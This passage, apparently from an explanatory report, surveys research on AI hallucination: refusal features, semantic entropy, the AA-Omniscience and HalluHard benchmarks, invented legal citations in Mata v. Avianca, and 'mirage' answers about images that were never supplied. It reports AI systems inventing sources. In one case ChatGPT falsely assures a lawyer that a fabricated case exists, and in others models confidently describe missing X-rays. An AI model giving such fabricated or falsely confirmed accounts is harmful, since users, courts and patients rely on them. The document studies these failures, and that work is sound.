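Boosting the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments show that these features can change the answer, but it is less clear how much they affect answers in ordinary use.

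### When the name is familiar but the facts are missing

The researchers also asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

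Several of the "known" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. Boosting the "known" features on the Batson question made the model invent a paper. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model didn't reliably know what he had written.

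This may be part of why models invent publications for real researchers, which the theory of rare facts in the previous section doesn't explain well. But the evidence is a single case, and the researchers who studied it qualify their explanation with "perhaps".

### Is declining the default in other models?

Javier Ferrando and colleagues had already found features in Google's Gemma 2 that activate for known entities and suppress refusals. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder likewise found internal patterns they could use to change a model's tendency to invent facts about unknown entities (*Where Confabulation Lives*). Later studies of small open models also found that a model's internal state carries information about whether it can answer, but they give much less support to the idea that models decline by default.

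*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events mention a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, although it got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony (it was Rod Steiger). The model seems to have learned to be cautious about recent dates, which is a poor substitute for detecting when it lacks the information to answer.

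Kazei then altered the model's internal state, a list of 2,048 numbers, just before its first word. Adding a second list of numbers moved the state in a direction associated with refusing. Most wrong answers then began like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the opening words alone worked equally well. Moving the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers intact, so Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and does not affect the model's knowledge.

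Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its scores for two possible first tokens, the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an admission of ignorance. The higher-scoring token matched what the model then did 97.6 per cent of the time. On unanswerable questions, the answer token scored higher in 27 per cent of cases.

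Nguyen and colleagues turned down parts of each network to see which ones mattered, and traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a median of 5 per cent of the parts. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. The order is nearly the opposite in Haiku, where the refusal is present from the start until recognition removes it.

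The two results can both be right. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked the passage needed to answer them, so there was often no unfamiliar name to recognise. The models also had different post-training. But Haiku's default does not necessarily hold for other language models.

Another study suggests why information about an unknown name may fail to produce a refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly using the model's internal state. Yet when the researchers shifted that state along the average difference between the groups, the model fabricated more. They also amplified a feature for unrecognised names up to fifty times without getting more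 refusals, much as Anthropic's researchers had found with Jordan.

The score is perfect partly because the names often look invented. The size of a name's initial numerical code, before the model has processed it, was enough to classify 83 per cent of cases correctly. But the model's state also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which spelling is less likely to explain. In Gemma, at least, the information seems to be present but to have little influence on the reply.

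### Asking the same question ten times

Users of commercial chatbots can't inspect the model's internal state, but they can ask a question repeatedly. In 2024 *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turned this into a measurement. The program samples several answers to a question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, if p(k) is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

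−Σ p(k) ln p(k)

The sum runs over the groups. The result is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

The counts below are made up to show the arithmetic, for a model that never declines.

| Question, asked ten times | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | pickleball 4, tennis 3, cricket 2, chess 1 | 1.28 |
| Jordan's sport | basketball 10 | 0 |
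| A paper by Karpathy | the same wrong title 10 | 0 |

Grouping by meaning matters because the model might phrase all ten answers differently, such as "Basketball" and "He played basketball." If all ten phrasings differed in each row and the program counted each as a separate answer, all three rows would score ln 10, or 2.30.

The method works on Batkin, where high entropy suggests a guess. But it gives Karpathy's wrong title the same perfect score as Jordan's sport, because it measures disagreement among the answers and a repeated error produces none. Sebastian Farquhar, who led the work, said so in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method can also raise a false alarm when a question has several right answers. For example, ten different papers that Karpathy actually wrote would score 2.30.

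*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests that hospitals use semantic entropy as a safety check. This check could catch a drug name that changes from one answer to the next, but it would miss outdated advice that a model had learned thoroughly.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* how many errors are this persistent. They put short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then varied the phrasing, the instructions and the sampling settings. For 62 per cent of the questions the models first got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer, while for 36 per cent every variation produced another confident error.

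Those figures come from prompts that asked only for an answer. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of questions it answered only with confident errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent. On another 32 per cent, the model never got the answer right but expressed uncertainty at least once. Many of the persistent errors were apparently guesses that the models would have withheld if the prompt had allowed it.

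Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors in the remaining 4 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the errors that rephrasing could fix. Results varied widely between detectors. Those that used the model's internal state did best on errors that rephrasing could not fix, and those that used its expressed confidence did worst. The model can still give a different wrong answer each time, so semantic entropy would catch some of these errors.

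Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for these persistent errors, whereas the semantic entropy paper uses it for arbitrary errors that change from run to run. A detection rate for "confabulations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

### What a single answer gives away

A company that builds on someone else's model may have only the question and one answer to go on. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, examined which errors a program can detect from so little. The program uses a sentence encoder, which represents each text as a point in space and places texts with similar vocabulary and topics close together. Marín sorts errors by where the answer falls:

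- *Unfaithful* answers ignore a document that the user supplied and stay closer to the question than to the document. Detecting them requires the document as well.
- *Confabulations*, in Marín's narrower sense, bring in material foreign to the topic, such as an invented institution or mechanism.
- *Factual errors within the frame* use the same vocabulary and sentence structure as the right answer. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" fits as well as "Canberra".

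To test this, a non-expert wrote false answers from memory to 212 questions, and Marín checked how often the encoders placed the true answer closer to the question than the false one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The encoders scored between 69 and 78 per cent, compared with 88 to 97 per cent on HaluEval, a standard benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. Marín attributes the gap to traces that the instruction to write something false leaves in the text, which would make detectors look better on such benchmarks than they are in practice.

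Detection varied widely with the type of subject. It reached 88 per cent on questions about how the world works. One false answer described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way of correcting protein folding, using vocabulary from the wrong branch of biology. Detection was only 57 per cent on technical questions with a standard form of answer, such as what a database command does, because a wrong explanation can use all the right terms.

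Marín tested errors within the frame using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Two standard detection methods did worse than chance, favouring the false answers, possibly because the true ones are longer and more hedged. Naming pickleball as Batkin's sport or giving a random date for a stranger's birthday is the same kind of error, so the wording doesn't show that the answer is wrong. This limit applies to detectors that compare wording, but a checker that can recall or look up the capital of Australia would reject "Sydney".

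### A typology borrowed from the clinic

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) proposes measuring what kind of confabulation a model produces, using a distinction that Kopelman drew in 1987 from patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulation is confident, elaborate and coherent. Provoked confabulation is a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. The proposal has a computable stand-in for each of three clinical signs:

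- The entropy of the model's token probabilities stands in for confident delivery.
- An elaboration ratio stands in for the amount of story around the answer.
- The gap between the model's self-reported and actual confidence stands in for failed self-monitoring.

The researchers applied these measures to 200 outputs from a small DeepSeek model answering trivia questions. With written reasoning switched off, the model declined 69 per cent of the questions and got 3 per cent right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17 per cent right, but 66 per cent of its answers were confabulations (29 per cent spontaneous and 37 per cent provoked).

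A simple count of right, wrong and declined answers would also have revealed the striking switch from declining to inventing. The typology adds the split between the two kinds, which agreed substantially with human labels on 50 examples. "Spontaneous" is a strange word here, because every output was a reply to a direct question. In this test it means "confident and elaborate". The split's usefulness will depend on whether the two kinds need different remedies, and results from one small model can't settle that.

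### AA-Omniscience: scoring knowledge and restraint

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards ambiguous ones.

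One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't sure, the question counts as not attempted. Models can't search the web and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades the answers.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Then

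accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so guessing raises the score on average only if the guess is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

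The launch results show how much the denominator matters. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, and the final one excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
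| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

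Scores have risen a lot since then, even though the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from October 2026, omits questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting leads on Artificial Analysis' live page, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. Some questions are public, so models could have trained on them, but scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

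The hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2, the best-scoring model, can be derived from its accuracy of 79 per cent and its net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 79 − 67 = 12 per cent of the questions. It failed to answer 21 per cent of the questions correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of those that it answered wrongly, 12/21 or about 57 per cent. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the rate lies between 51 and 63 per cent.

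This figure is derived, but it is consistent with the published rankings, in which Claude Fable 5.2 is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. The same calculation using Claude 4.1 Opus's net score of 4.8 at launch gives 49 per cent, close to the 48 per cent the company reported.

The lowest current rates are 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High), and 8 per cent for the much smaller LFM3-1.7B. The two Gemini models' low rates come with fewer correct answers. Neither model has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither can have answered more than about 66 per cent of the questions correctly.

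A low hallucination rate is even less informative about a small model. Suppose a small model with a rate of 8 per cent gets 5 questions in 100 right. It would also get about 8 wrong, so roughly 60 per cent of its answers would be false. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is about 13 per cent, again ignoring partially correct answers. An answer from Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore much more likely to be correct, despite the model's far higher hallucination rate.

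The net score combines knowledge and restraint, but it assumes a single fixed penalty for errors. With a 9-point penalty, which corresponds to a 90 per cent confidence threshold, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and a model that declined every question would score higher.

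## Invented citations in courts, books and research answers

An invented citation should be easier to detect than an invented birthday, because anyone can look up the source. In the best-known case, though, the lawyers responsible kept relying on invented citations after searching for the source and finding nothing.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked it for "specific holdings" and "more cases". The chatbot "complied by making them up", according to Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any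 of the decisions it cited.

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. This answer wasn't an independent check, because it came from the same source as the invented case, which was already part of the conversation.

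The lawyers eventually admitted that six decisions were invented. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. He put much of the blame on their conduct after the warning, and wrote that the record would have been quite different if they had admitted the truth in March.

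### Regular form, arbitrary content

The citation for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, at page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Legal texts contain so many citations in this format that a model learns it easily. But no rule connects a dispute about an airline ticket with the number 1339, so a model that hasn't memorised the number can only guess, and the guess will have the right format.

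Other parts of a citation are partly predictable, which makes an invented one more convincing. A case about the Montreal Convention probably has an airline in its name. ChatGPT also gave *Varghese* a panel of three real judges, two of whom sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The excerpt was much less convincing. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that it began with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then switched to Anish Varghese, who had been denied a seat on an overbooked flight.

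The citation format also makes invented cases easy to catch. Federal Reporter volumes are full of real decisions, so an invented page number usually leads to one. The citation given for *Varghese* leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, an unrelated case. *Varghese* itself cited six decisions that did not exist as cited, and Castel found other cases at all six locations.

### Missing sources, unsupported claims and misquotations

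The fake *Varghese* opinion contains three different kinds of false citation:

- **A source that does not exist.** *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* is an invention.
- **A real source that does not support the claim.** *In re Rimstat* is a real decision with a correct citation, but it says nothing about the bankruptcy rule in question. It concerns penalties for misconduct by lawyers.
- **A misquotation.** *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is a real Supreme Court decision, but the words that *Varghese* quotes from it are not there.

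Some false citations use the name of a real case. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision about damages after a death, but ChatGPT cited it as a 2008 ruling by a different court on a different question.

A checker can discover in a minute that a source does not exist. A misquotation takes longer to find because the checker has to obtain the text and search it, and an unsupported claim can take longer still because the checker has to understand what the source says. When the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers, Claude told him that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The paper describes poetry workshops about environmental change, did not study memory and contains no such figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), he writes that he caught the error only because the paper was his.

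Asking a model to fix its own citations is a poor substitute for checking them. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were missing from the rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

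### *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026 the American film-maker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is changing people's idea of truth. Within a week the New York Times asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he acknowledged that AI tools had produced false or misattributed ones. He had disclosed in the book that he used ChatGPT and Claude while working on it.

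The errors varied. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said a quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views on emotion. A remark Meredith Broussard made in an interview appeared as a passage from her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although he said it did not misrepresent him. A reader who knew his work well could have accepted the altered quotation as real.

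Rosenbaum said that he had marked in his notes for the book which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations word for word. That assumption is reasonable when an author works from a recording or a printed page, but not when a chatbot has supplied the words, because it can invent a quotation that agrees with everything known about the speaker. Wired said that its own editors had verified every quotation in the excerpt it published. Rosenbaum has since suggested that publishers should require authors to trace each quotation to its source.

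### How many there are

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November 2026. According to figures that Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor, took from the database, about two-thirds of the cases it held in October came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there.

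Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The parties include lawyers and people representing themselves. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, so it measures how often courts catch and discuss the problem.

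Quarterly counts suggest that court cases involving hallucinations have declined since February 2026, when the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

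The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin will presumably add more cases from recent months. Subtracting the four figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database on 29 December 2025. He seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then.

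A fall could also reflect a change in the kind of error. In the incidents up to December 2025 that Social Science Space examined, invented cases were the most common error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They are the easiest for an opponent to spot. If newer tools cite real cases but describe them wrongly, fewer errors will come to a judge's attention, even if the total stays the same.

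Scientific papers contain far more invented references than court records do. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Non-existent references rose sharply once language models came into wide use, and were especially common in manuscripts that showed signs of AI-assisted writing. They disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if models fill in author names they have seen often. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.

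### HalluHard: checking whether the source supports the claim

Yin's audit looked for references that don't exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether real sources support what models cite them for. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions are based on papers cited 5 to 30 times, which a model is unlikely to know well.

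Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, then a second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up, and later another. Every question carries an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. For law, research and medicine, an automated judge then checks the answers:

1. It extracts individual claims, each with its cited source, and the researchers sample five from each answer.
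2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. It fetches the full text of promising pages, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one example from the paper, a model wrote that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI's researchers used, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the right paper, but that paper requires reference answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed the second check. An older automated checking method, which reads only search engine snippets, could easily miss such an error.

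Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for software packages, functions and options that don't exist. An answer that contains even one of these fails.

The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for the two models that the researchers tested both without and with web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
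| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate of any configuration, at about 30 per cent. Search greatly reduced the rates for research and medicine, but slightly raised them for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Opus on programming.

With search, the share of claims with a bad reference on research questions fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims were harder to eliminate. Since a claim fails if either check fails, the figures imply that even with search, about 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims and 23 per cent of Opus's had a sound reference that did not support them. This fits the suspicion that better tools replace invented cases with misdescribed ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025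 finding that legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, and the same pattern may explain why.

These rates count a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. Without search, a model told to cite must also recall sources from memory, which is where it is weakest. Part of the remaining problem is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers they hadn't read in full. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with human checkers 97 per cent of the time about references but only 88 per cent about content. The two humans agreed with each other about content 92.5 per cent of the time.

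The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and current ones probably do better. Within the GPT family, without reasoning or search, the average fell from 71.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 58.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. More reasoning helps less reliably than newer models do. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 25.7 per cent at the highest setting, but Opus stayed at about 45 per cent at every setting. Both models cited more distinct sources as they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

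### Later turns and half-known sources

In law, research and medicine, hallucination became more common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since each new answer depends on everything written before it. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. This shows that models repeat their mistakes, but other causes may also contribute, such as follow-up questions that ask for more obscure detail. In programming, hallucination became less common, because conversations began with broad requests to build something and narrowed to a single function or bug, which gave models fewer opportunities to invent things.

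A separate experiment used 350 short questions. Some were about real papers with fewer than 50 citations or works by little-known artists, while others used the same wording about papers and artworks that the researchers had made up. Models were more likely to decline the questions about made-up items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item has left some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with someone else's paper.

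### Why readers don't check

Checking whether sources support claims is slow. The two postgraduate students who tested HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours to extract and check roughly 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first. Few people would spend that long checking a chatbot's answer, particularly if it reads well.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The conversational style weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and human judgement. Access to a verification website helped restore some scepticism.

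Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools available. Some participants always checked and others never did, so the decision to check seems to depend more on the user than on the answer. A warm tone made participants more likely to agree with wrong answers. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to look for a second source.

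## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Suppose someone photographs a mole and asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, but the upload fails without their noticing. The chatbot receives only the text and should reply that there is no picture. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) simulated this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They told the model that one image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe an image of "my skin mole" and give a final diagnosis. Melanoma was among its most common diagnoses.

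They ran the request 200 times with different random seeds, and did the same for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram and a pathology slide. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, a category that combines blank replies, refusals and replies that pointed out the missing image. Diseases together made up a larger share of the answers, and they included heart attacks and cancers that need urgent treatment. This result comes from one model, and a prompt that demands a final diagnosis may make the model more likely to name a disease. Wrongly reporting a normal result could do just as much harm. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, it wrote a report in the standard radiology format and said there was no acute problem.

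Asadi and colleagues use the term **mirage** for such an answer, which describes nonexistent visual input without any sign of doubt. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a real task, because here the model proceeds as if it had an input that nobody sent. A mirage is still a confabulation, but it fills a gap in the prompt rather than in what the model has learned.

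### Phantom-0

To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that are not supplied. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, which include radiology, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. The researchers sent each question as text alone through the interface that developers use, then had GPT-5 judge whether the reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

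The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a number plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with its textbook features. Anyone who compared the two replies would realise that something was wrong, but most users put a question to only one model and ask it only once.

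The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Developers who test models on images often add an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, because it improves accuracy when there is an image. The instruction also implies that visual evidence exists. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction to Phantom-0, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

In ordinary chat apps, the same models pointed out the missing image more often, so the figure of 60 per cent is a poor estimate of what happens when someone forgets to attach a photo. Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1". A failed upload could therefore be worse than a forgotten photo if the app still indicates to the model that an attachment exists, but the study only simulated such failures.

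### The mirage score

Models also answer many image questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six established benchmarks, using the same prompts with and without the pictures. Three of the benchmarks are medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). The others are MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and two tests of video understanding, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. For each model and benchmark they calculated

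mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) correctly without images. With images, its accuracy was 76.0 per cent. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was therefore 63 per cent.

GPT-5.1's mirage score of 63 per cent overstates how much of its performance is independent of the images, because it includes lucky guesses. The questions have four options and the prompt said the model must choose one, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right. A model that could only guess without the images and scored 76 per cent with them would still have a mirage score of 25/76, or 33 per cent. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives GPT-5.1 a score of (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 45 per cent, so the questions do still leak their answers.

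Luck matters even more on VQA-RAD, because all 430 questions in the version used have yes-or-no answers. A model that gets 70 per cent right with the images and guesses at random without them would get about 50 per cent right without them, for a mirage score of 50/70, or 71 per cent.

Asadi and colleagues report that models averaged 70 to 80 per cent across the six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones towards the top. These figures are not corrected for chance. They also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding images. Counts elsewhere in their paper contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA it scored 32 per cent without images and 69 per cent with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it went from 38 to 78 per cent, a gain of 40 points.

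Some of the leaked information probably comes from the training data. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about how those tests are written. The prompts for all three medical benchmarks named the benchmark.

### Outscoring radiologists without an X-ray

The most striking result involves ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images at all. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, leaving out the X-rays. On held-out test questions it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that described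 the missing X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. (A later section deals with correct answers that come with faulty written steps.)

The Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the test answers in pretraining. It must have learned patterns in the questions and their options that point to the right answer. A program can therefore beat radiologists on ReXVQA without being able to read X-rays, so a high score is weak evidence of that ability.

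The result is much weaker evidence of how the frontier models got their scores. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and the radiologists had no comparable preparation. The small model's score can show that the test is easy to game, but not that the frontier models gamed it.

### Telling the model to guess

The researchers also ran GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks with a prompt telling it that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three. GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects when it wasn't told that the image was missing, worse in five and equally well in two.

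Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. Otherwise it behaves as if it had an image and exploits patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They accept that this is only an inference. The extra instruction also asked for a reason and made the prompt less like the usual benchmark format, and either change could have lowered accuracy.

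Benchmark designers often tell a model to guess without the image, to find questions that don't require it. Whatever explains the effect, this check will miss questions the model would have answered correctly if it hadn't been told the image was missing.

### Removing the questions that leak

The researchers propose a repair called B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison on the benchmark without images, discards each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the full benchmark and then on the cleaned one.

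| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean discarded about three-quarters of each benchmark, but luck could account for much of this. If three models guessed independently at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 58 per cent of them (1 − 0.75³), so B-Clean would discard more than half of a benchmark even if the models did no better than chance without the images. With five options, as on the two medical benchmarks, it would discard 49 per cent. Running each model several times without images, and discarding only the questions it consistently gets right, would reduce this problem.

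Every model got all the questions that remain after cleaning wrong without the image, so the answer the wording suggests to a model is usually wrong. A model that relies even slightly on the wording will therefore do badly. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM after the benchmarks were cleaned with B-Clean. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that leaks had distorted the original rankings, but the new gaps between the two models amount to only about five questions on one benchmark and ten on the other. The researchers recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, not for measuring absolute ability.

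### Does a model ignore an image it has?

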